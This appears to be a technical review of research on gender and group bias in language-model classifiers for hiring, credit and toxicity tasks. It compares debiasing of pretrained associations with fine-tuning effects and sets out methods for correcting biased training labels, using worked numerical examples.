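A correlation between models doesn't show what happens when someone changes one model and trains it for a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, an early language model, on two tasks. In the first, the model predicted people's occupations, from a list of 28, using more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The researchers compared how often it was correct for biographies that had used "she" and for those that had used "he". In the second, it classified almost 130,000 Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, and they counted how often it wrongly labelled harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

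Before fine-tuning, the researchers subtracted a gender direction from the model's embeddings at various strengths, added random noise to the embeddings, or replaced the model with one that had random weights and no pretraining.

Debiasing reduced the associations but barely changed the decisions. At every strength of debiasing, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even the model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the ordinary one (a correlation of 0.93), although it was less accurate (80.4% compared with 86.3%). It had no earlier associations, so it must have learned most of that pattern from the biographies. For toxic comments, the correlation was lower, at 0.64. Some gaps shrank a little, but the largest, such as the one for "gay", did not.

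Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare the influence of the original associations with that of the fine-tuning data.

| Difference in the model or data | Corresponding difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Association with "she" lower by 0.3, the reduction that debiasing achieved for nurses | Recognition of "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies 0.5% higher |
| Share of "she" biographies in an occupation higher by 10% | The same ratio 6.5% higher |
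| Negative sentiment towards a group higher by one standard deviation | False alarms 3.7% higher |
| Share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group higher by 10% | False alarms 6.3% higher |

For nurses, the advantage for "she" biographies grew slightly, rather than shrinking, when the occupation's link with "she" was weakened.

Balancing the fine-tuning data did not work either. Equalising the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94). When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained model still had nearly the same pattern of false alarms (0.93), but the pattern disappeared in the model without pretraining (0.09). The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Pretraining therefore mattered most where the fine-tuning data contained no relevant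 examples. For the engineering firm, this suggests that an association from pretraining could still affect applicants from a group that hardly appears in its files.

The bias in this study's data is mainly unequal frequencies, not unfair decisions. The biography labels record what people do, so that experiment contains little historical label bias. Human annotators labeled the comments, and the researchers acknowledge that prejudice in those labels could distort their measurements.

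There is some evidence that a correction can survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained models on one or more tasks with an explicit penalty for bias, then gave them a new output layer and trained them on another task without the penalty. It reports that this can reduce bias in the later task, based on tests across hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. These models were corrected while they were trained on a task, whereas Steed and colleagues edited the embeddings directly, so a model may retain one kind of change better than the other.

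### Words about a group and texts by its members

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the weak link between association bias and fairness is unsurprising. They distinguish how a model represents words about a group from how well it works for that group's members. In their thought experiment, four groups speak the same language, and each uses the name of one other group as an insult.

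| Speakers | Name used as an insult | Another negative word | A positive word | A neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | "eastern", 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Easterners | "western", 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Westerners | "southern", 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Southerners | "northern", 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A sentiment classifier trained on their posts learns that all four names are negative. A developer who wants to be fair to northerners then removes the association between the word "northern" and sentiment. This doesn't help northerners as users, because they never use the word, and it harms southerners, who do. If every post is a single word, the classifier now has no evidence about the sentiment of a quarter of the southerners' posts.

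Correcting a classifier's associations with the words for a group improves it for the group's members only if they use those words more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. On Twitter, for instance, Democrats mention Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of the group use them differently.

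They also compared 13 language models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA families. They measured associations between pronouns and 60 occupations in three ways. To measure fairness, they used sentences with a missing word, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", that men and women had already completed. A model is fair by this measure if its predictions match women's choices as often as men's. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger associations by one of the three association measures, but one of the smallest fairness gaps.

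Cabello and colleagues report only whether each correlation was positive or negative. In their published scores, the correlations between the size of each association measure and the size of the gap in precision are −0.04, 0.19 and −0.03. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.55 to 0.55, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

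Cabello and colleagues measured fairness by how well a model works for the people who use it, whereas most employers want to know how a hiring system treats the people described in a text. Cabello and colleagues note that the coreference test of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the people mentioned in the sentences rather than the people who wrote them.

People write their own CVs, and women are much more likely than men to write "captain of the women's football team". The in-group assumption is therefore plausible for some words that matter in hiring, and weakening a harmful association with that phrase could help the women who use it. Reference letters are different because someone other than the candidate writes them.

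### Which source matters most in toxicity detection

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) tried to rank the sources of bias. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on part of a set of 400,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, then compared the models' errors on comments about different genders, races and religions. They considered the associations the models had before fine-tuning, differences between groups in the share of toxic comments, and differences in the number of comments about each group. They call the last source overamplification, although Shah and colleagues used that word for a model exaggerating differences in its data.

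Because the original test comments about different groups were not comparable, the researchers first swapped identity words so that every group appeared in the same sentences. On this balanced set, higher bias on CrowS-Pairs went with larger error gaps between groups, but higher scores on a sentence-level version of WEAT went with smaller gaps, and StereoSet scores had no consistent relationship with them. On the unbalanced set, none of the three measures had a consistent relationship with the gaps. With only three models, these correlations are weak evidence for any general rule.

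The remedies' results are more informative. The table shows recall gaps in percentage points for four of the nine combinations of model and attribute.

| Model and attribute | No remedy | Associations removed before fine-tuning | Swapped copies added to the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 3.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| ALBERT, religion | 10.9 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 16.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
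| BERT, race | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Removing associations before fine-tuning had mixed effects on fairness and usually did not improve it. Adding swapped copies helped much more, except for race in two of the models. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that unequal representation in the data is the most influential source of bias and the best one to correct. They also tried removing the group directions after fine-tuning, which eliminated many of the gaps but left the models little better than guessing.

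The ranking has two limitations. The researchers made the balanced test and the swapped training copies by the same method, so the test favours training on swapped copies. They also left out label bias because they had no information about the annotators, so the experiment cannot show whether unfair labels matter more or less than the sources of bias they compared.

### Unlearning stereotypes before decisions about money

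The best evidence for transfer in current language models comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on questions such as "Who are wealthy?", lowering the probability of the stereotyped answer, "men", and raising that of "women". The training objective also penalised any difference between the two probabilities. Without this penalty, Gemma and Phi overshot and answered "women" almost every time. Another term kept each model close to its original behaviour on other questions.

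They then used the models to predict whether people were employed (22,835 records from a US survey), earned more than $50,000 (48,842 US census records) or were good credit risks (1,000 German credit records). A program turned each record into sentences, including "sex is male" or "sex is female". The researchers tested two versions, one in which they trained a simple classifier on the language model's fixed embeddings and another in which they fine-tuned the language model.

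The next table gives results for the fine-tuned models before and after unlearning. The stereotype gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. The other columns show differences in selection rate between men and women, all in percentage points.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 56.0 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
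| Gemma 2 | 61.4 → 9.2 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 41.8 → 2.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Unlearning removed between 85% and 93% of the stereotype gap, but the average difference in selection rates fell only from 15.9 to 15.1 points. With unchanging embeddings, the difference fell from 14.6 to 13.9 points. The largest increases and decreases were both in the credit data, where 1,000 records are too few to measure a shift of a few points reliably.

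The original abstract reports improvements in selection rates of up to 82%. In the revised results, unlearning alone reduced fairness gaps by about half at most. Reductions of 80% or more appeared only with gender-swapped copies of the training records or self-debiasing (prompting the model again to revise its answers), with or without unlearning. Self-debiasing alone cut Llama's selection gap in the credit data from 5.0 to 0.3 points. Accuracy hardly changed on the two larger datasets.

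The fine-tuned models' selection gaps shrank in eight of nine comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). That test counts how often a gap shrank, not by how much, so the benefit could be very small. It also treats the comparisons as independent, although they share models and datasets. The gap in accuracy between men and women did not improve significantly (p = 0.089), although Arzaghi and colleagues write that every fairness measure did. They accept that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between the size of an association and the fairness of later decisions. They tested only binary gender and data that began as tables, so the results may not apply to CVs.

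### Why the studies disagree

The type of model does not seem to be the main explanation for the weak link between associations and decisions, because it appears in old embeddings, fine-tuned language models and prompted ones. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When forced to guess, seven of the eight clearly linked the elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities. The probability of high status that Gemini assigned was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones.

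The same models then scored identical profiles under different surnames for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three had no consistent bias. The correlation between a model's surname associations and the effect of surnames on its decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), though eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

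Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found biases in prompted decisions that largely matched the models' word associations. The model had little other information when it decided who should lead which workshop, whereas the profiles in the surname study contained four kinds of relevant evidence. An association may therefore have more influence when there is little evidence, as with an applicant who has just left school. The surname profiles were also artificial, and Lukk's experiment with requests for money suggests that models behave more evenly when a prompt resembles a test.

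The amount of task training can explain more. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers. One gives the applicant's sex, +1 for men and −1 for women. The other measures engineering, but because of a stereotype association it equals skill + 1 for men and skill − 1 for women. If the firm trains a linear model on fair ratings equal to 10 × skill, the best fit is

score = 10 × engineering − 10 × sex

The second term cancels the association exactly. Suppose instead that the managers added 5 points to every man's rating and subtracted 5 from every woman's. The best fit becomes 10 × engineering − 5 × sex, and a man scores 10 points more than an equally skilled woman. If the firm debiases the engineering number before training, the best fit is 10 × engineering + 5 × sex, and the gap is still 10 points.

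| How the system was made | Gap with the association | Gap after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fair ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on biased ratings | 10 | 10 |
| No task training, 10 points per unit of engineering | 20 | 0 |

Real training is less thorough, because data are limited and an embedding may not separate sex from skill so neatly. Some of the association can therefore survive training, and debiasing could then have a small effect like the one Arzaghi and colleagues found. Debiasing did not clearly help more when they kept the embeddings fixed than when they fine-tuned the models, but even a simple classifier can learn to offset an association when the text states each person's sex.

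The experiments with matched word lists show that poor measures account for part of the disagreement. Elsafoury and colleagues also criticise Steed and colleagues for measuring associations with sentence templates, which can carry meanings of their own. That criticism does not affect the comparison with a model that had no pretraining, because that model had gaps in the biographies without any earlier associations to measure.

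Biased or unequal task labels can hide the benefit of debiasing in two ways. First, a model trained to reproduce the labels will relearn their group differences, as in the second row of the table. In the census data, men had high incomes much more often than women, so an accurate model would select more men even without a stereotype. Second, biased labels can make an improvement look like a failure. If the system selects a qualified woman whom the managers had rejected, a test against their decisions counts that as an error. But biased labels cannot explain every failure, because the biographies recorded people's actual occupations and debiasing still hardly changed the gaps.

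## Correcting biased labels

If managers penalized a group in their past decisions, a model trained on those decisions can relearn the penalty even after stereotype associations are removed from its embeddings. A firm that suspects its labels are biased can replace them, change how training uses them, or keep them and restrict the model's inputs.

In the audit example of 10,000 applicants, assessors wrongly rejected 40% of qualified minority applicants and 5% of qualified majority applicants. They wrongly accepted 5% of unqualified minority applicants and 20% of unqualified majority applicants. If applications show clearly who is qualified, and the errors within each group were random, a model trained on these decisions will score applicants by their estimated chance of being labelled "accept", giving 60% to qualified minority applicants and 95% to equally qualified majority applicants. Any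 ranking by score will then put the minority applicants lower.

### Collecting better labels

The simplest remedy is to have better assessors judge the cases again. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism, which took more than 20,000 judgements. Li and colleagues showed with census data and tweets that buying more labels from the original assessors, though easier, can make the bias worse.

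Old hiring decisions are harder to relabel than comments. Sengamedu and Pham (2023) point out in *FAIRLABEL* that firms often no longer have the detailed information behind a decision.

Language models can relabel text cheaply, but they make systematic errors of their own, so relabeling with them may replace one group-dependent error with another. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model's labels matched the original human ones for 86.4% of texts. The model labeled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and only 270 texts not hateful that people had labeled hateful. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech and found widespread bias and strong sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

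A compromise is to relabel a small random sample and use it to correct the rest. Suppose careful assessors review 200 of the 3,000 minority applicants and find 52% of them qualified. The old file has "accept" for 35% of those 200, but for only 32.5% of all 3,000, so the sample happens to contain slightly too many strong applicants. The corrected estimate is 52 + (32.5 − 35) = 49.5%. Prediction-powered methods apply the same arithmetic to training:

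loss = loss on trusted labels + λ × (loss on cheap labels, all cases − loss on cheap labels, trusted cases)

The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and λ sets how heavily the cheap labels count. The bracket averages zero, so errors in the cheap labels add no bias. However, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the number of trusted labels, *n*, limits how precise such a method can be, however many cheap labels there are. They therefore accept some bias in return for less random error. Their method applies a fraction *a* of the full correction:

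*a* = *B*² ÷ (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

*B* measures how far the cheap labels push training in the wrong direction, and *S*/*n* is the random error from having few trusted labels. If *B*² and *S*/*n* are equal, the method makes half the correction. The method beat earlier ones at training language models with scarce human feedback, but the experiments did not concern bias against groups. Using it for that purpose is risky because *B* is an average over everyone. Serious errors against 3% of applicants would hardly change *B*, so the method would keep relying on the old labels. Calculating the correction separately for each group would avoid this.

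### Reweighting towards a fairness target

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, keep every label but change how much each one counts. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness rule, such as equal acceptance rates, and that the assessors tried to be accurate but were biased. Under these assumptions, the observed labels are the closest version of the true ones that contains that amount of bias, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

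For equal acceptance rates, this assumption implies that the bias multiplied the odds of "accept" by the same factor for every member of a group. Reversing it requires one number per group, λ, which sets two weights:

weight of an "accept" = *e*^λ ÷ (1 + *e*^λ)

weight of a "reject" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^λ)

Nobody knows λ in advance, so the program finds it by trial. It starts with λ = 0, which gives every label a weight of 0.5, and trains a model. In the example, the model's average score is 32.5% for the minority and 50% for everyone. The program multiplies the shortfall of 0.175 by a step size, here 1, and adds the result to the minority's λ. An "accept" for a minority applicant now has a weight of 0.54 and a "reject" 0.46. The program retrains the model with these weights, measures the gap again and repeats until the average scores are equal.

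| | Final weight of "accept" | Final weight of "reject" | Score of qualified applicants | Score of unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60% → 86% | 5% → 18% |
| Majority | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95% → 91% | 20% → 12% |

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between ten minority applications, four of which were accepted. Without weights, it scores each at 40%. With the final weights, the four acceptances count for a total of 3.2 and the six rejections for 1.2, so each score rises to 3.2/4.4, or 73%.

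Reweighting shrinks the gap between equally qualified applicants from 35 points to about 5. Some of the gap remains because the method assumes that random mistakes change everyone's odds by the same factor, and they do not.

The greater weakness is the fairness target. Assessors who made no mistakes could have produced the same file if applications were imperfect evidence. For example, 60% of minority applicants with a strong application might really have been qualified, compared with 95% of majority applicants. The program would compute the same weights and would now overrate the minority applicants. Isley and colleagues make the related objection that forcing equal rates can penalise qualified people in some groups. Jiang and Nachum also offer a version that aims at equal treatment of qualified applicants, but it has to use the observed labels as a substitute because nobody knows who was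 truly qualified.

In tests on five standard datasets, reweighting produced the smallest violation of the chosen fairness rule in 15 of 20 comparisons with other methods. On US census incomes, it reduced the violation of equal selection rates from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The error rate was measured against the recorded labels, so the test cannot show whether the model's predictions came closer to the true ones.

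In another experiment, where the true labels were known, Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the training labels on images of handwritten digits to "2". Ordinary training on these labels produced a model that classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for reweighting and 97.9% for training on the correct labels. But they had given the program the true share of 2s, and an employer doesn't know the true share of qualified applicants.

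### Correcting the loss for each group's error rates

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, replace the fairness target with estimates of how often the assessors erred. Let *r* be a group's wrongful rejection rate and *a* its wrongful acceptance rate. The corrected penalties are

for a recorded "accept": [(1 − *a*) × *L*(accept) − *r* × *L*(reject)] ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*)

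for a recorded "reject": [(1 − *r*) × *L*(reject) − *a* × *L*(accept)] ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*)

*L*(accept) is the ordinary penalty if "accept" is the right answer, and *L*(reject) the penalty if "reject" is. Suppose the ordinary penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With the minority's rates of 40% and 5%, the penalties become:

| Decision on file | Penalty if the model accepts | Penalty if the model rejects |
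|---|---|---|
| Accept | −0.73 | 1.73 |
| Reject | 1.09 | −0.09 |

The penalty is now larger for contradicting an "accept" than for contradicting a "reject", because a minority applicant's rejection is more likely to be a mistake than an acceptance is. Among qualified minority applicants, 60% are labeled "accept" and 40% "reject". A model that accepts them all has an average penalty of 0.6 × (−0.73) + 0.4 × 1.09 = 0, and a model that rejects them all has an average penalty of 1. Both averages are the same as with correct labels.

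With the right rates, the corrected loss raises the scores of qualified applicants in both groups to 100%. But if the firm's new assessors repeat some of the old mistakes, and it estimates the minority's wrongful rejection rate at 25% instead of 40%, qualified minority applicants will score only 79%, while qualified majority applicants score 100%. The two rates must also add up to less than 1. At a total of 0.9, the division multiplies every penalty by ten, along with any random error. At 1, qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to have "accept" on file, so the labels can't help tell them apart.

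Relabelling a sample can show how often each group's labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues instead estimated this from the existing labels, by finding records whose labels contradicted a classifier's predictions. They tested the method on datasets about income, credit, crime and law school, after flipping labels at a different rate for each group. All the models in the next table were also constrained to keep error rates similar for men and women. The gap is the largest difference between men and women in any error rate, measured against the original, unflipped labels.

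| Data | Measure | Original labels | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gap | 0.5 points | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Income | Accuracy | 83.8% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| German credit | Gap | 0.7 points | 2.7 points | 11.1 points |
| German credit | Accuracy | 74.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

The correction worked well on 32,561 income records but badly on 1,000 credit records, probably because the corrected penalties vary too much to average out in a small dataset. On the original income labels, which had no known errors, it raised the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%, because the method had estimated errors in labels that may have been right.

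Imposing a fairness rule on wrong labels without correcting the loss for the label errors can make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels at random and required the model to recognise high earners equally well among women and men. Its accuracy for men fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, even though the men's labels had not been changed.

### Decoupled Confident Learning

A firm can also delete the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Confident learning trains a classifier on the labelled data and looks for people whose label contradicts a confident prediction. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label (*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024), which is false when assessors treat groups differently. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky,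 2023) therefore applies the method to each group separately.

The program first trains one classifier per group on the observed labels. It scores each person with a version of the classifier that was not trained on that person, since otherwise the classifier could memorise the label. For each group, it then calculates the average score of people labelled "accept" and the average score of people labelled "reject", and uses these averages as thresholds. Finally, it removes each "reject" whose score is at or above the "accept" average, and each "accept" whose score is at or below the "reject" average.

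Here are the thresholds for the 10,000 applicants, with those from a single classifier for comparison.

| | Minority classifier | Majority classifier | One classifier for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with "accept" | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Average score of people with "reject" | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The 600 wrongly rejected minority applicants score 0.60, which is above the minority's own threshold of 0.56, so the program removes all of them. With one classifier for everyone, the threshold is 0.77, so the program keeps all 600 and the minority's wrongful rejection rate stays at 40%. The program still removes the 175 wrongly rejected majority applicants, who score 0.95.

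A single classifier can also fail because the evidence of quality differs between groups. Li and colleagues built a synthetic test with the same group sizes and error rates as this example, but arranged the two features so that the best dividing lines for the two groups were almost at right angles. A single line mostly fits the larger group. Ordinary confident learning deleted many correct minority acceptances and left the minority with a higher wrongful rejection rate than random deletion did. Separate classifiers for each group found more of the errors in both groups, and a larger share of their deletions were correct.

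The second test used real posts that people had judged for hate speech in two ways. The observed label came from a single question, and the reference came from a more laborious measure that combines ratings on eight aspects, such as humiliation and incitement to violence, and excludes inconsistent raters. For posts about young adults and about older people, separate classifiers found significantly more of the labels that disagreed with the reference than ordinary confident learning did, with similar precision. They mainly reduced the share of hateful posts labelled harmless. The test covered only the age of a post's targets, not the dialect of its writer. Li and colleagues also checked only the remaining labels, not the decisions of a model trained on them.

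Pruning works only if, within each group, qualified people are more likely than unqualified people to be labeled "accept". Suppose the assessors had rejected 96% of qualified minority applicants and accepted 5% of unqualified ones. Qualified people would then score 0.04 and unqualified people 0.05, and the program would remove every correct label and keep every wrong one. In practice, pruning would fail even before the scores reversed, because no classifier can reliably separate scores of 0.10 and 0.05 in a small dataset. Within each group, the errors must also be unrelated to the rest of the application. If managers rejected nearly everyone with a career break, the classifier would learn to do the same, and its predictions would match the wrong labels.

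The method can also treat real uncertainty as label error. If 60% of minority applicants with strong applications were actually qualified, it would delete the other 40% even though their labels were correct.

Even perfect pruning changes the mix of people in the file. In the example, it removes 600 qualified minority applicants, so only 39% of the remaining minority applicants are qualified, compared with 54% of the majority. A model could learn from this that minority applicants are weaker and apply that pattern when an application is ambiguous. Weighting the remaining records to restore the original proportions would help, but requires an estimate of those proportions.

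### Changing labels instead of deleting them

Sengamedu and Pham change suspect labels, which keeps those 600 people in the file. They train a classifier on the majority only and apply it to the minority. Where it predicts "accept" for an applicant whose recorded label is "reject", they change the label to "accept". In an optional second step, they train a classifier on the minority and use it to change some majority acceptances to rejections. On synthetic data with known bias, the method had a correct-flip rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a classifier trained on everyone, but it also made slightly more wrong flips.

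The method holds minority applicants to the majority's standard, including any leniency the majority received, and it fails if the evidence of quality differs between groups. On real data, Sengamedu and Pham measured success by how close the groups' selection rates became. Until the rates are equal, changing any minority label from "reject" to "accept" improves that measure, even if the original label was correct. *GFLC* (2025), which handles errors that depend on a person's features as well as their group, also aims at equal selection rates. Jiang and Nachum warn that a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

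For text, a language model can check the labels. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a text and its existing label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model could have copied the existing label, so when it gave a different one, they took this as a sign that the existing label was unreasonable and replaced it with the model's. They trained a small classifier on the resulting labels for two emotion datasets and measured F1, which is 1 for perfect labelling.

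| Labels | GoEmotions | SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Corrected in training and test data | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Corrected in training data only | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Language model's own labels, without seeing the originals | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The tiny gains appear only where the same procedure had also changed the test labels, so they are weak evidence that the corrected labels are better. In a separate test on reclaimed slurs, the procedure did noticeably worse with labels that assumed the writer belonged to the group. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in using it in sensitive settings. Using it on posts in African American English could repeat the mistake that made the original labels on those posts suspect.

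### Preference data

In preference data, the labels are raters' choices between pairs of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction called robust DPO, for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on such pairs. If raters pick the wrong answer with probability *ε*, the loss becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − *ε*) × loss as recorded − *ε* × loss with the answers swapped] ÷ (1 − 2*ε*)

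This is the formula of Wang and colleagues with both error rates equal to *ε*, and it fails when *ε* reaches 50%. A single rate suits random errors, which the guide puts at 5% to 20% of most real data, but not raters who consistently mark down answers in one dialect. Those raters' errors are concentrated in certain pairs and all go the same way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise finds that errors in public preference datasets are common and depend on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

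Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters towards the same error, but they have no data showing that this happens. Collecting more ratings would not average out such an error, just as a majority vote does not remove a prejudice that most assessors share.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness rules to the training of reward models. On US employment records, its version of equal rates reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. For preferences, however, the rule concerns how often the model agrees with the human choice, so a model that reproduced the raters' prejudices equally well for every group would satisfy it.

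### Judging success without true labels

To check whether a correction worked, the firm needs a trusted subset of applications, which it can sample, relabel and scale up to the full file as in the audit. Accuracy and error gaps on the old labels cannot show this, and equal selection rates show it only if the groups are equally qualified. The firm must not use the same trusted cases to estimate error rates or choose thresholds. If it needs trusted labels for those tasks too, it should split the sample in two.

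It can then compare how often a model trained on the original labels and one trained on the corrected labels reject qualified applicants in each group. If the subset contains 200 qualified people from each group, and a model rejects 40% of them in one group and 5% in the other, the 35-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. A subset of this size is large enough to confirm that a correction has cut the gap from 35 points to 15, but not that it has cut a gap from 10 points to 5.

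A quicker way to check pruning or flipping is to have the careful assessors read 100 of the minority rejections that the program would change. If they consider 90 of those applicants qualified, most of the changes correct real mistakes. If they consider only 50 qualified, half of the changes remove or reverse correct decisions. The assessors should also read 100 rejections that the program would leave alone, because a program that changes very few labels can get all of those changes right and still miss most of the bias.

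## Separating the two sources in one system and comparing remedies

In their admissions study, Isley and colleagues added a known amount of bias to the labels, so they could separate its effect from that of the representation. They then compared four remedies on the same applications.

### The admissions experiment

Each of the 1,112 applications to the master's programme included a CV, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Most of the admissions officers' scores, which the study treats as the true labels, were between 10 and 17. To bias the labels, the researchers drew a random number for each applicant, with an average of *b* and a standard deviation of 1, and added it to men's scores and subtracted it from women's. At *b* = 1, a man's label is on average 2 points higher than an equally good woman's. They tried values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

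One of OpenAI's embedding models turned each of the four types of document into 250 numbers. The researchers added some structured data but left out gender. They then trained a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to predict the labels from these roughly 1,000 numbers. They scored each application with a model that had not been trained on it.

For the counterfactual pairs, a language model marked the pronouns, titles, family roles and single-sex organisations that revealed the applicant's gender, and a program replaced them. Each version also got the name of a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. The researchers did not change the transcripts, or interests and professions that are more common in one gender, such as ballet or engineering.

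### Deriving the gap

A model trained on biased labels learns the average label of applications with similar embeddings. That average is the average true score plus the average error in the labels. If a share π of those similar applicants are men, then

average error = π × *b* + (1 − π) × (−*b*) = *b* × (2π − 1)

If the embedding reveals nothing about gender, π is the same for everyone, so the error shifts all scores equally and favours nobody. If it reveals gender perfectly, π is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the model reproduces the full difference of 2*b*. In between, switching an application from its female to its male version raises π by *d* on average, which raises the score by 2*b* × *d*. Adding the baseline gap, which is there even with true labels, gives

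gap = baseline gap + 2*b* × *d*

With the study's estimates, the gap at *b* = 1 is −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in men's favour.

If the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, the share of women would fall as *b* grew and reach almost zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class would also fall, because men with lower true scores would replace women with higher ones.

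*d* differs from the accuracy with which a program can guess gender, which researchers often report as an AUC. This is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, and random guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 99.6% for OpenAI's embeddings and 98.2% for an open-source alternative, but *d* was only 0.67 for the alternative. At *b* = 1, label bias would therefore add 1.34 points to the gap with the alternative, compared with 1.82 with OpenAI's embeddings. A tester should therefore estimate *d* directly, by swapping the signals and recording how far the estimated probability moves.

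An employer can also start from a measured gap and use the formula to calculate how much each source contributes. Suppose the engineering firm measures a gap of 1.18 points on its counterfactual pairs and finds that *d* is 0.91. It then relabels a sample of old applications and finds that its managers scored men 2 points too high relative to women. Label bias accounts for 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points of the gap, so the remaining −0.64 points must come from the representation.

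The formula assumes that the error in a label depends only on gender, which may not be true of real managers. If they penalised only women with career breaks, for example, the formula would be a rough guide at best. The formula also fits linear models better than others. Isley and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, followed the predicted line less closely.

### A gap without biased labels

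Isley and colleagues also show how the baseline gap, which favours women, can arise from correct labels. In a linear model, the counterfactual gap is the sum of the average changes that the swap makes to each number in the embedding, each multiplied by the model's weight on that number. A gap arises whenever the swap changes numbers that help to predict the score. Gender can help to predict the score because it stands in for a relevant fact missing from the embedding.

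Suppose public service is worth 2 points, and 50% of the women and 20% of the men have done it. The embedding reveals gender but not public service. The best available prediction adds 1.0 point for every woman (2 × 0.5) and 0.4 for every man (2 × 0.2), which gives a counterfactual gap of −0.6. The predictions are right on average for each group but wrong for individuals. A man who has done public service gets 0.4 points instead of 2, and a woman who hasn't done any gets 1.0 instead of 0.

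The gap nearly disappears in models with richer information, which supports this explanation. The officers' own scores also support it. Among applicants alike on the criteria the officers care about, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41), so they do not seem to have favoured women.

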